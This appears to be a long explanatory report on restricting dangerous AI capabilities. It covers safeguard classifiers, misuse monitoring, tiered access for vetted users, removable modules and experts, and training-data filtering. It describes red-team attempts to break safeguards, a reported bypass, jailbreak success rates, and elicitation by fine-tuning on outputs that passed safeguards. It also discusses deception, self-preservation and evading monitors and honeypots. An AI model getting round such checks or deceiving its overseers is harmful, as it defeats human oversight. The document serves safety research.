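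Outside testers found Anthropic's safeguards hard to break. Fable 5.1 uses a probe to screen all traffic for cybersecurity content and a second model to decide what to block. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests without getting a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) from Fable 5.1 alone, though four sessions produced one with help from a less capable model. Another firm, Gray Swan, ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful information on two, both dual-use. Anthropic describes defeating the safeguards as "extremely difficult, though not impossible".

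### Monitoring and bans

Account monitoring can detect misuse spread over many conversations, and because it runs after the model has answered, it doesn't delay honest users. But staff can review only the conversations that software selects for them. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses Claude to make this selection. After each response, the system prompts Claude to report whether the conversation involved a harmful request, what kind of harm, and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier classified as harmful and 94% of the most urgent ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

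These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count misuse that both classifiers missed. The urgency score matters because 1% of a million harmless conversations is 10,000. Still, Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

The main drawback is the loss of privacy. To monitor for misuse across conversations, someone has to store them. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that customers have to allow 30 days of data retention to use Fable, which some businesses won't accept. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that in November 2026 Anthropic began public testing of a system that looks for misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud.

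A developer that detects misuse can do more than ban the user. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including suspected state hacking, surveillance of dissidents and biological misuse. Anthropic used the cases to strengthen its safeguards and passed intelligence to governments and other companies where appropriate. But detection can come late. Zhang and colleagues mention a 2025 case in which suspected state-sponsored hackers had already used Claude to try to break into roughly 30 organisations by the time Anthropic stopped them.

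Filtering a capability out of the weights doesn't by itself produce evidence of who is seeking that capability. A developer that hosts a filtered model can still monitor it, though, and would learn who asked for help the model couldn't give.

### Changing a restriction after release

A developer can revise a restriction within days. Anthropic released its model Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and by 11 June it had replaced one safeguard, on the development of advanced language models, with one that sends requests to a weaker model.

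Anthropic next trained a new classifier to block a reported way around the cybersecurity safeguards. The report had led to US export controls on the model. By the time Fable 5 returned on 1 July, the classifier stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That figure covers only one technique. Repairing a safeguard also can't take back anything users obtained before the repair, although Anthropic says this bypass exposed only routine defensive work.

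In August, Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In tests, the number of biology requests that went to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Users could now get help with laboratory results and symptoms, but the classifier still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic says waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months. If Anthropic had instead filtered biology out of the training data, it would have had to teach the model the subject before the model could offer that help.

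Developers can also adjust a restriction when attackers' other options change. Anthropic has proposed a scale for ranking bypasses that accounts for this. A bypass scores higher if it takes attackers further beyond their existing tools, works on more tasks, needs less effort to turn into an attack and is easier to discover. Anthropic gives the example of a bypass that lets a model find Log4Shell, a famous flaw in widely used software. That bypass would have been serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

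Restrictions also let a developer treat people differently when they ask for the same thing. A penetration tester and a criminal may send identical requests, and no change to the weights can separate them, because the difference lies in who they are and whether the target system's owner has agreed to the test. OpenAI refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers higher risk, and both companies give vetted users more access.

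### What happens outside the developer's control

These restrictions work only while the developer, or a company acting for it, controls the machine the model runs on. Even then, the developer can't control what people do with the answers. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning an open-weight model on answers that passed a leading model's safeguards could close about 40% of the gap in hazardous chemistry between it and an unrestricted leading model. Companies already face unauthorised copying of this general kind. Anthropic says that only one of the misuse cases in its September report involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class, and that it was a case of illicit distillation.

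## Giving different users different capabilities

A developer can let some people use a capability and keep it from others, either by checking who is asking or by running different weights for different users. Companies already check who is asking, but running different weights within a single model is still at the research stage.

### Checking the person as well as the request

Biologists, like penetration testers, may send the same request as someone who means harm. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of asking which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs to know this, and so does someone who wants to change a virus so that antibodies no longer recognise it. Either could claim to be a vaccine researcher, so a system that judges only the conversation has to answer both or refuse both.

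Wybitul proposes that models refuse these borderline requests by default and that users unlock answers by proving who they are. Experts would sort a subject into categories by risk and choose a check for each. Basic biology would stay open to everyone. Protocols for editing genes might require an identity check, which costs less than two dollars per person, and questions about viral surface proteins might require a biosafety certificate. As the model wrote an answer, a classifier would identify its category, and the system would look up whether the user had passed the required check. If not, the system could refuse and show the user which check was missing. When the classifier was unsure, the system could hold the answer for review.

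When a developer already refuses a request, allowing it for verified users gives honest users new access and adds little risk if the checks are strict. Requiring verification is harder to justify for questions that models now answer freely, because honest users would have to do extra work. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of requests. But the system would link people's names to sensitive questions, and researchers in some countries can't get the certificates. A certificate also shows that someone is trained but doesn't show that they have good intentions. This is less of a problem because a trained virologist with bad intentions needs a model's help less than a novice does.

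### Getting the tools to defenders first

In cybersecurity, withholding a capability from everyone can leave people less safe. Attackers may find a similar one in an open-weight model, steal one or build their own, while defenders lack a tool they could have used to repair security flaws. A developer can try to avoid this through differential access, which means giving defenders better access than attackers. The developer can promote low-risk tools to everyone, offer riskier ones to vetted users, and limit the most dangerous to a handful of users.

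When choosing which defenders get access, the developer weighs how securely each could handle the model and how many people depend on its work. A maker of widely used software might come before a small business, because one repair protects all its customers. A small hospital may need help badly but lack the staff to run or protect the model. A specialist could instead test the hospital's systems and share the results.

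Anthropic started a programme of this kind in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and that Anthropic was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations that could meet its security requirements. These included power, water, healthcare and communications companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

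OpenAI at first gave access more widely than Anthropic did, as Axios reported in *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). In April it was adding levels to a programme that gave more powerful tools to users who passed stricter checks. Anthropic has since widened access too. In June it released Fable 5 to the public and gave the less restricted version, Mythos 5, to a small group of defenders. Security teams and life scientists can now apply for the current version of Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

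### Who gets in, and who doesn't

Since Fable 5.1, the public version has been able to look for software flaws, but requests for penetration testing, exploit writing or scans of compiled programs go to a weaker model, as Anthropic explains in *Made with Fable 5.1*. People who need more access can apply for one of three tiers, which Anthropic introduced in October 2026 and describes on its *Cyber Verification Program* page.

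| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Main evidence | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Proof of identity and a description of the work | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Also proof of professional standing, such as an accreditation or a credited discovery of a flaw | Up to 75 |
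| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Also authority to test such systems; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government | Up to 25 |

Approved users still face restrictions. Every tier forbids extortion, attacks that knock a service offline, and mass destruction of data. Organisations must also declare that they protect their accounts, for example by replacing access keys at least every seven days, and the two higher tiers require background checks on staff. These conditions matter because a criminal who takes over an approved account gets the same access as its owner.

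People on Anthropic's free plan can't apply, and even a skilled independent tester can't get permission to write exploits. A small testing firm without accreditation or similar proof must have been in business for at least a year and employ two certified testers. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and about places where someone could force an approved user to hand over access. When Mythos 5.1 launched, only US organisations could use it. Governments can narrow access further. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone in June after a White House directive against their use by foreign nationals, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

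OpenAI now has two tiers of access for cybersecurity, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Individuals can apply for Blue, but only businesses can get Red. Blue reduces refusals on some models but, on its own, not on the newest and strongest, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. Red also reduces refusals on those models and gives access to a specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber. The more advanced GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval. OpenAI considers applicants' identity, intended use and risk, and how much they could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Those criteria are vaguer than Anthropic's lists of accepted evidence, so a rejected applicant may find it harder to know what to improve.

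Access in biology depends more heavily on belonging to an institution. OpenAI's trusted access programme requires a verifiable identity, an affiliation, authority to apply for the organisation, and a proposed use. *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a separate OpenAI scheme for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. Anthropic developed its own biology programme with the US government and enrolled a first group before opening applications. Anthropic's approval for cybersecurity work doesn't loosen its biology safeguards. Researchers outside these programmes must use the public versions. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a backlash among AI researchers when they learned that Fable 5 would send biology and chemistry questions to an older model.

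These programmes also give AI companies power over other firms. Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), points out that security firms now compete on access to models as well as on talent and data. A security firm that fails Anthropic's review may lose customers to a rival that passes. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw a firm's access at its own discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

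### One model with removable modules

Fable and Mythos run on the same weights, so an unapproved user who defeats Fable's safeguards reaches the capability that Anthropic reserves for approved users. Wybitul noted that a separate model for each group would avoid this, but a developer might have to train and run dozens. Wybitul therefore sketched a single model with a specialised part for each sensitive subject, then only a theoretical idea. A year later, in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) built and tested a similar design called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM).

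Each layer of a standard language model includes a block of units, called an MLP, that transforms the signal for each token. GRAM keeps one large MLP as the core and puts a small module beside it for each dual-use subject. The layer adds up their outputs:

layer output = core(x) + s₁ × module₁(x) + s₂ × module₂(x) + …

Here x is the signal entering the layer, and each s is 1 if the developer has switched that module on and 0 if not.

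During training, the label on each batch of text determines which parts learn from it. Only the core and the virology module process virology text. The algorithm then updates the virology module every time, but the core only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). With general text, the algorithm always updates the core, and it sometimes switches on a random module so that the core learns to work with or without one. Knowledge specific to virology therefore builds up mainly in the virology module. The developer can switch that module on for an approved virologist and leave it off for everyone else, and no prompt can turn it on.

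Some virology still reaches the core. To measure how much a model can do with a module off, Roland and colleagues use a compute ratio. They train an ordinary model on all the data and record how its prediction error on each subject falls during training. They then find the point at which the ordinary model had the same error as the model they are testing:

compute ratio = training the ordinary model needed to reach that error ÷ its full training

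For example, suppose the ordinary model trains for 100,000 steps, and its error on virology text is 3.0 after 30,000 steps and 2.5 at the end. If a GRAM model with its virology module off also has an error of 3.0, its ratio is 30,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.3, which means it predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did after 30% of its training.

The ideal ratio is at least 1 for subjects the user is allowed to access and 0 for the rest. But even filtering the training data doesn't reach 0, because a model that has learned English can predict much of any English text. In a trial on children's stories, a model trained without stories about deadlines still scored 0.65 on them, and GRAM scored 0.61 with its deadlines module off.

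### How well the modules worked

For the main experiment, Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. They compared this model with five filtered models, one trained on the general data alone and four trained on the general data plus one subject each. GRAM roughly matched the filtered models on general text, the subject the researchers had switched on, and the subjects they had switched off.

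It also resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, whereas fine-tuning mostly reversed maximum entropy unlearning. But this attack was light, using about half a million tokens of text on the removed subject. The heaviest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 600 times as much text.

GRAM did better than filtering when half the training data had no labels. Its average compute ratio on the subjects meant to be missing was 0.60, against 0.85 for filtering, where a lower number means better removal. Filtering can't remove a virology paper that nobody has labelled, so the model learns from it along with the general data. GRAM trains on unlabelled text with every module on. Roland and colleagues suggest that once labelled examples have made a module specialise, it absorbs most of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text, though they haven't confirmed this. GRAM's advantage matters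 because no classifier finds every relevant document. However, real classifiers also mislabel some documents, and this experiment tested only missing labels.

The researchers then tested seven sizes of model, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, with virology on and the other three subjects off. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. As the models grew, they fell further behind an ordinary model on the missing subjects but not on general text or virology. This may be because small models mostly learn general language from any text, while larger ones also learn the details of a subject and so lose more without it. Larger models also resisted fine-tuning better, partly because the researchers used the same amount of fine-tuning text for every size. They trained the two largest sizes only once.

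Offering five combinations of subjects took one training run instead of five. Four modules allow 16 combinations, so one run could replace even more. The model was just as good at virology with all four modules on as with one, so a developer could sell different combinations to different customers without retraining the model.

No one knows whether this would work in a leading model. Roland and colleagues measured how well their models predicted text, not what the models could help someone do, and the researchers don't know whether post-training would strengthen or weaken the separation. They also warn that a dangerous capability may be impossible to separate from useful ones if they overlap heavily. Even if the method works, developers may not want the extra complexity in their training systems.

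### Adding removable experts to a finished model

A developer has to build GRAM in before pretraining, so it doesn't help with a dangerous capability discovered in a finished model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for that case, REX (Relocating into Removable Experts). It works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3.5, one of three open-weight models tested, has 256 experts in each layer, and the router picks eight for each token.

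REX adds eight new experts to each layer by copying existing experts that the model uses more for dangerous text than for ordinary text. In further training, dangerous text changes only the new experts and ordinary text changes only the old ones, whose dangerous knowledge fades. The router learns to send text on dangerous subjects to the new experts. The developer can then keep those experts for approved users and delete them from the public version.

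With the new experts in place, Qwen3.5 answered 80.8% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. Without them it answered 32.4% correctly, and its score on a broad exam of general knowledge was only 2.9 points lower. Deleting the experts only reduced the WMDP score to 62.9%. Jin and colleagues got the rest of the drop by applying representation misdirection to the experts that remained.

REX helps a developer keep its own post-training from restoring a capability, but it doesn't remove the capability durably enough to protect open weights. After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, the public version's score had risen only to 42.8%, while a model that had received only representation misdirection went from 44.1% to 78.3%. However, the researchers did this fine-tuning with the dangerous experts attached and deleted them afterwards, which removed much of the relearned knowledge. Someone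 who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the model without them, its score rose from 32.4% to 63.0%, even though they had left life sciences out of the fine-tuning text.

### A filtered model with a restricted library

A developer could also leave the knowledge out of the model and put it in a library of documents that the model can search only when answering approved users. A filtered model can still use facts it is given, so it could look up papers to answer a virologist's question. The developer could add or withdraw documents without retraining, end a user's access immediately, and record which documents each request used.

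A model that has learned from thousands of papers may make a connection that a search would miss. The single-abstract questions in *Deep Ignorance* didn't test for such connections. The library also protects only material that outsiders can't easily find, because an unapproved user can paste public papers into the prompt.

If approved users need deeper expertise, the developer could further train a copy of the filtered model on the missing material and give only those users access. Roland and colleagues call this model branching. It costs much less than training two models from scratch, but the developer has to keep both running, even if few people use the specialist one.

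### What a thief would get

All these designs can keep a capability from an ordinary user of a hosted model. They differ more when someone steals the weights.

| Design | An unapproved user who defeats the safeguards gets | A thief with the full weights gets |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights, different rules (Fable and Mythos) | The whole capability | The whole capability |
| GRAM | About what a filtered model can do | The whole capability, if the modules are included |
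| REX | What remains after deletion and unlearning | The whole capability, if the dangerous experts are included |
| Filtered model with a library | What the model can do without the library | The filtered model, without the documents |
| Filtered model with a specialist copy | What the filtered model can do | Depends on which model the thief takes |

Verifying users doesn't protect against theft, because a thief doesn't need an account. GRAM's switches don't either, since anyone with the complete model can turn on every module. But a developer could store the modules separately. Each module in the 800-million-weight model had about 49 million weights, so a developer could keep the virology module only on a few well-guarded machines that serve approved virologists. A thief who broke in elsewhere would get only the core. The developer would lose some of the convenience of serving everyone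 from the same machines.

With a library, the thief would also have to steal the documents or collect similar ones. Collecting them would be easy for viral proteins and harder for secret or scattered material.

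## Which behaviours can be separated from the rest

Keeping dangerous knowledge in a separate module, copy or library works only if the developer can tell what belongs there. Some capabilities may overlap too heavily with general knowledge to be separated this way, which Anthropic calls an open problem for both filtering and GRAM. A behaviour is a poor candidate for removal, however dangerous, if removing it would make the model much less useful.

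Developers face this problem when deciding how strict to make a filter. Chen and colleagues found that an overly strict filter for weapons material mainly damaged the model's ordinary chemistry and biology. Rathi and Radford tried filters that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. The stricter filters came closer to removing only medical knowledge if the model was large enough, but they also made the models somewhat worse at everything. Part of the difficulty is that a classifier picks out text about a subject, while the developer wants to remove the text that builds the capability, some of which may not look related to the subject.

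### Precise knowledge and general tendencies

Filtering biology out of the training data made the models in *Deep Ignorance* much harder to misuse, but filtering out toxic text has sometimes made models harder to control. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because filtering works against precise knowledge, such as scientific or engineering facts, which a model can learn only from a small share of its training documents. They doubt that it works against propensities such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, because these require no precise knowledge.

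A model that has never read about a certain bird flu experiment is unlikely to guess which mutations the experiment produced. But a model can insult someone using words it learned from novels and news reports. Willingness to comply is even harder to filter out, because developers deliberately train models to follow instructions.

### What filtering does to toxicity

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that filtering toxic text out of the training data made a language model less likely to write such text but also worse at recognising it. Poorer recognition could make it harder for the developer to teach the model later what to avoid.

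Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this by adding toxic text on purpose. They trained versions of a model with a billion weights on a fixed amount of clean web text, plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum whose content they treated as almost entirely toxic. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data. The researchers then applied several methods for making the models less toxic. These are the toxicity scores on one set of 3,000 prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100 where lower is better:

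| Method applied after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |

Steering finds the direction in a model's internal signals that goes with toxic text and pushes the signals the other way as the model writes. Weak steering gives the fairest comparison, because it left the version trained on 4chan posts and the clean version almost equally good at predicting ordinary text. Strong steering did more damage to the 4chan version. Fine-tuning on good answers barely changed the clean version and left the two about equally toxic.

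Li and colleagues think a model that has seen little toxic text represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated ideas, so steering it away from toxicity disturbs those ideas too. More examples give the model a more distinct representation of toxicity. In support of this, probes recognised toxic text slightly better in a version trained with 4chan posts. Steered models were least toxic when these posts made up 10% of the training data, and became more toxic again above that level.

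The researchers also ran an automated jailbreak on 200 harmful requests. Without steering, it succeeded about 80% of the time against both the clean version and the version trained with 10% 4chan posts. With strong steering, it succeeded 46% of the time against the clean version and 38.5% against the other. These results come from one small model, and the versions trained with 4chan posts were also trained on more text in total.

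*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem with filtering out harmful content in general. The researchers scored web text from 0 (safest) to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different selections of it. They then gave the models ordinary safety training and fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, which tends to weaken refusals. Afterwards, the model trained only on the safest text complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for the model trained on unfiltered text.

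Rewriting the riskier text worked better than leaving it out. For example, the researchers turned a web page showing a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. Adding rewritten text to the safest text lowered the rate to 33.6%. It fell to 25.1% when they added dialogues refusing harmful requests, and to 20.0% when they added essays on why such requests are wrong. Filtering did little harm compared with the benefit of these additions. Before the mathematics fine-tuning, an ordinary model and one trained with the full set of safety methods both refused nearly everything, so a simple test of refusals would not have shown the difference.

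O'Brien and colleagues then attacked two of these models, one filtered and one not. When they fine-tuned both on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant. It was much easier to manipulate with examples of compliance in the prompt. Circuit breaking, which had worn off quickly when they used it to hide biology knowledge, worked well against these attacks.

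These results support the hypothesis but do not settle it, because the biology and toxicity experiments used different models, filters and attacks. Something other than the type of behaviour could explain part of the difference.

### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

Rathi and Radford's best token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions more readily than an unfiltered model did, whereas a model may need to see toxic text to learn to avoid it. They attribute this difference to how familiar the words are. Medical terms are new to a filtered model, so it can learn to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. Toxic remarks mostly use ordinary words, so the model has to understand what makes them hurtful.

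Probes on the filtered models could tell medical text from other text almost as well as probes on an unfiltered model, but they were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. A model filtered for virology might therefore learn to refuse the whole subject but be unable to separate dangerous questions from harmless ones. A developer who wants that distinction would need a separate classifier trained on virology.

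### Detailed virology and vaccine work

Detailed virology is precise knowledge found in few documents, but vaccine researchers and gene therapists need much of it too. One question in the WMDP benchmark is which viral vector (a virus used to carry genes into cells) works in both dividing and non-dividing cells. A filter that makes a model fail this question counts as a success on the benchmark, although the answer is useful to anyone developing a gene therapy.

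*Deep Ignorance* found that filtering spared other knowledge, but that finding doesn't cover this overlap. O'Brien and colleagues measured harmless biology with high-school and college questions, leaving out those on virology and medical genomics because they had too much in common with WMDP. The filtered models kept the biology a student needs, but the test can't show how much a vaccine researcher would lose.

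The protein experiments come closer to measuring that loss. Maiwald and colleagues tested how well their models predicted the effects of mutations. Such predictions can help a vaccine designer as well as someone trying to alter a virus. When they filtered out viral proteins, the correlation between the largest model's predictions for those proteins and laboratory measurements fell by 0.124 on average.

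Most of this fall came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, where the correlation dropped by 0.342. For the family that includes influenza, it dropped by only 0.018. Similarly, the models' ability to predict viral sequences fell most for human viruses that weren't on the researchers' list of pathogens of concern. One likely reason is that filtering can remove only what a model would otherwise have learned, and the unfiltered models were best at predicting retrovirus sequences. A filter can therefore set back HIV research while doing little to hinder work to make flu more dangerous. However, the figures for single families come from only a few sets of measurements.

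A developer that removes only some of the biology from a model's training data, to protect useful research, may leave most of the model's knowledge of biology in place. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the training data for its open-weight model gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets by about half. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not cut in this way. The two models differed in other respects, so this is only weak evidence that a model can learn most of a subject from half the documents.

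Virology can be separated from most of what the public uses a model for, but not easily from the work of a fairly small group of specialists. It is therefore a reasonable candidate for removal from a public model, as long as the developer can give those specialists a version that has the knowledge. The filter used to remove it would still have to be narrow enough to leave doctors and patients with good answers about infections.

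### Finding software flaws and fixing them

Finding flaws in software is harder to separate from useful work. A model has to trace how data moves through a program and find where the program accepts input it shouldn't. Programmers do the same when they debug, and nobody can repair a flaw without first finding it. Thinking Machines, which publishes open-weight models, points out in its statement *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that these models could help defenders repair flaws before anyone exploits them, or help attackers break into large numbers of unrepaired systems.

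This ability is a general skill rather than a propensity or a set of rare facts, and a model can pick it up from ordinary code and from practice at programming. Filtering out hacking manuals might remove ready-made attacks and the names of techniques, but the model would still be able to read code closely. Wallace and colleagues note that further training for harmless purposes, such as improving general science or cybersecurity skills, can make a model more dangerous.

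Writing a working exploit might be easier to separate than finding the flaw it uses. According to a reply to O'Brien's online comments, language models are better at spotting and patching insecure code than at exploiting it, because an exploit often requires several steps in the right order with little feedback. That gap has since narrowed. By April 2026, according to Thinking Machines, Claude Mythos Preview was writing exploits without human guidance. But exploit writing is still a distinct task that a restriction can target. For example, Anthropic's public model can look for flaws, while requests to write exploits go to a weaker model.

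O'Brien would like to know how much offensive cybersecurity knowledge a filter can remove without harming ordinary software engineering. He thinks this may be difficult, but says he once thought the same about biology. Roland and colleagues separated cybersecurity from other subjects in GRAM, but they measured how well the model predicted text on the subject. A model could be poor at predicting an article about hacking and still find a flaw in a program it has never seen.

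Developers also have a commercial reason not to risk weakening a model's programming ability, which is one of the main things customers pay for. Unless someone shows that a filter can leave that ability intact, restricting use is the better choice for hosted models, even though the potential harm is severe.

### Deception and self-preservation

Deception and self-preservation, such as resisting shutdown or retraining, are tendencies. A model that deceives someone has to keep track of what that person believes and predict how they will react. It needs the same abilities to teach, negotiate or spot a fraud. No filter could remove these abilities without ruining the model for ordinary use.

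A filter might still remove knowledge that would help a model deceive people. Chen and colleagues suggest leaving out research papers that describe effective strategies for deception, sabotage and cheating in training, along with documents that encourage such behaviour. Rathi and Radford suggest filtering out material on how developers test and monitor models, including honeypots, which are staged situations that tempt a model to misbehave. Neither group has tested these ideas. Details of a particular monitoring system are precise and appear in few documents, so they fit the hypothesis well. But a model without them could still be inclined to deceive and would be less useful to safety researchers.

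To change the inclination itself, developers usually train the model to behave differently, and they can start in pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic documents to the training data gave models a better starting point, with only a marginal effect on their general abilities. The method did not obviously require filtering the rest of the data. As in the experiments by Maini and colleagues, adding data seems to have mattered more than removing it.

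Later training can help too, but its effects don't always spread beyond the situations it covers. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026) describes training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models then almost stopped misbehaving when they faced fictional dilemmas of their own. When the researchers instead trained on examples resembling the test, the models did better on the test but no better in separate audits. Jack Lindsey, of the Anthropic team that studies how models work internally, cautioned in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and may change Claude's behaviour only in narrow contexts.

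Good behaviour in tests can't show that a model would never deceive anyone. A developer who can't remove a tendency to deceive has to keep monitoring for it and limit what the model can do unsupervised.

### Working out what the filter removed

Even if a filter removes a subject cleanly, a strong model might be able to work it out again. One reply to O'Brien's comments makes this objection using bombs as an example. Someone could avoid the word "bomb" and ask for a compact device that releases a lot of energy very quickly, and the model might work out an answer from physics and chemistry. Novels and news reports that mention bombs would provide further hints. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove physics and chemistry altogether or weaken the model's reasoning, and either would make the model much less useful.

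The commenter conceded that language models had so far been bad at this kind of inventive work. Models have since become much better at reasoning, so this is less reassuring now.

A model can also learn a surprising amount from very little text. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned some basic French from phrases scattered through its English training documents. They warn that a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages a filter misses, or from a few examples it finds with a search tool. That would reverse the trend in their experiments, in which filtering worked better on larger models.

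The usual reply is that general principles are not enough for laboratory work. Someone who understands how a virus infects cells may still not know which conditions keep a culture alive or why one step of a procedure keeps failing. People learn such things through trial and error, and often don't write them down. This practical detail would be harder for a model to work out or look up than the basic science.

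The protein experiments partly support both sides. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, those trained without viral proteins still made 36% of the gains that unfiltered models made in predicting viral mutations, although the margin of error is 13% to 60%. Some of what they learned from other proteins evidently carried over. In the two largest models, filtering did less damage to predictions of a viral protein's stability than to predictions of viral fitness. Maiwald and colleagues take this as a sign that some kinds of prediction carry over better than others. This roughly fits the reply, because stability depends on physical principles that apply to all proteins, while fitness depends more on how a particular virus lives.

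Wallace and colleagues provide some evidence on practical detail from trying to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible in biology. They trained it to use a web browser and on specialist data, including laboratory procedures with deliberate mistakes for it to find. It became very good at written questions and did better than experts on one set, but it was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in procedures. Having it answer repeatedly and taking the most common answer didn't help.

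On the other hand, the same model did well on a test of tacit knowledge, the know-how people usually pick up in the laboratory, so some practical detail was within its reach. The experiment dates from August 2025, and today's leading models are considerably stronger. Because gpt-oss had been trained on plenty of biology, the experiment shows which skills are hard to acquire but gives little evidence about whether a model could rebuild a subject missing from its training data.

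Looking something up is easier than working it out, and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use facts that someone gave them. Filtering therefore protects only material that a search wouldn't find. Rathi and Radford add that a model rebuilding a missing subject would have to reason about it at length, which gives classifiers more text for detecting the user's aim, though this helps only when the model is hosted.

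None of these experiments tested a filtered model that was also a strong reasoner. A developer could run this test by filtering the training data for a model nearly as capable as its best, letting the model search and reason for as long as it needs, and asking indirectly for the missing knowledge. If the model did nearly as well as an unfiltered one, the subject would not be separable at that level of ability, even if filtering had worked on every smaller model.

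## How severe the harm is, and whether one failure is enough

Even if a developer can separate a dangerous subject cleanly, removing it takes something away from honest users, so the developer has to ask how much harm the removal would prevent. That depends on the size of the harm, which company safety frameworks rely on heavily, and on whether one failure is enough to cause it. Suppose criminals use a model to steal $10 billion a year in millions of small frauds. A restriction that stops 99% of the frauds saves $9.9 billion a year. But if one engineered virus would do $10 billion of damage, and 100 people try to get a model's help in making it, a restriction that stops 99 of them may save nothing, because the remaining person could still make the virus.

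The fraud and the virus cause the same amount of harm in total, but fraud losses grow with each success, while the virus can do all its damage after one. Some material, most clearly sexual images of children, is wrong for a model to contain at all, so the harm doesn't depend on anyone's success.

### When one success is enough

Let q be the chance that one attempt gets past the restrictions, and n the number of attempts. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − q. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others, the chance that all of them fail is 1 − q multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

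chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − q)^n

Even a restriction that seems very reliable can fail when enough people test it:

| Attempts (n) | Chance of at least one success if q = 0.001 | If q = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 63% |

Reducing q tenfold allows only ten times as many attempts at the same overall risk. To keep the chance of even one success to 1% over 10,000 attempts, a developer would need q to be about one in a million. The Google probe described earlier missed more than 8% of short attack requests, although a developer would combine it with other defences.

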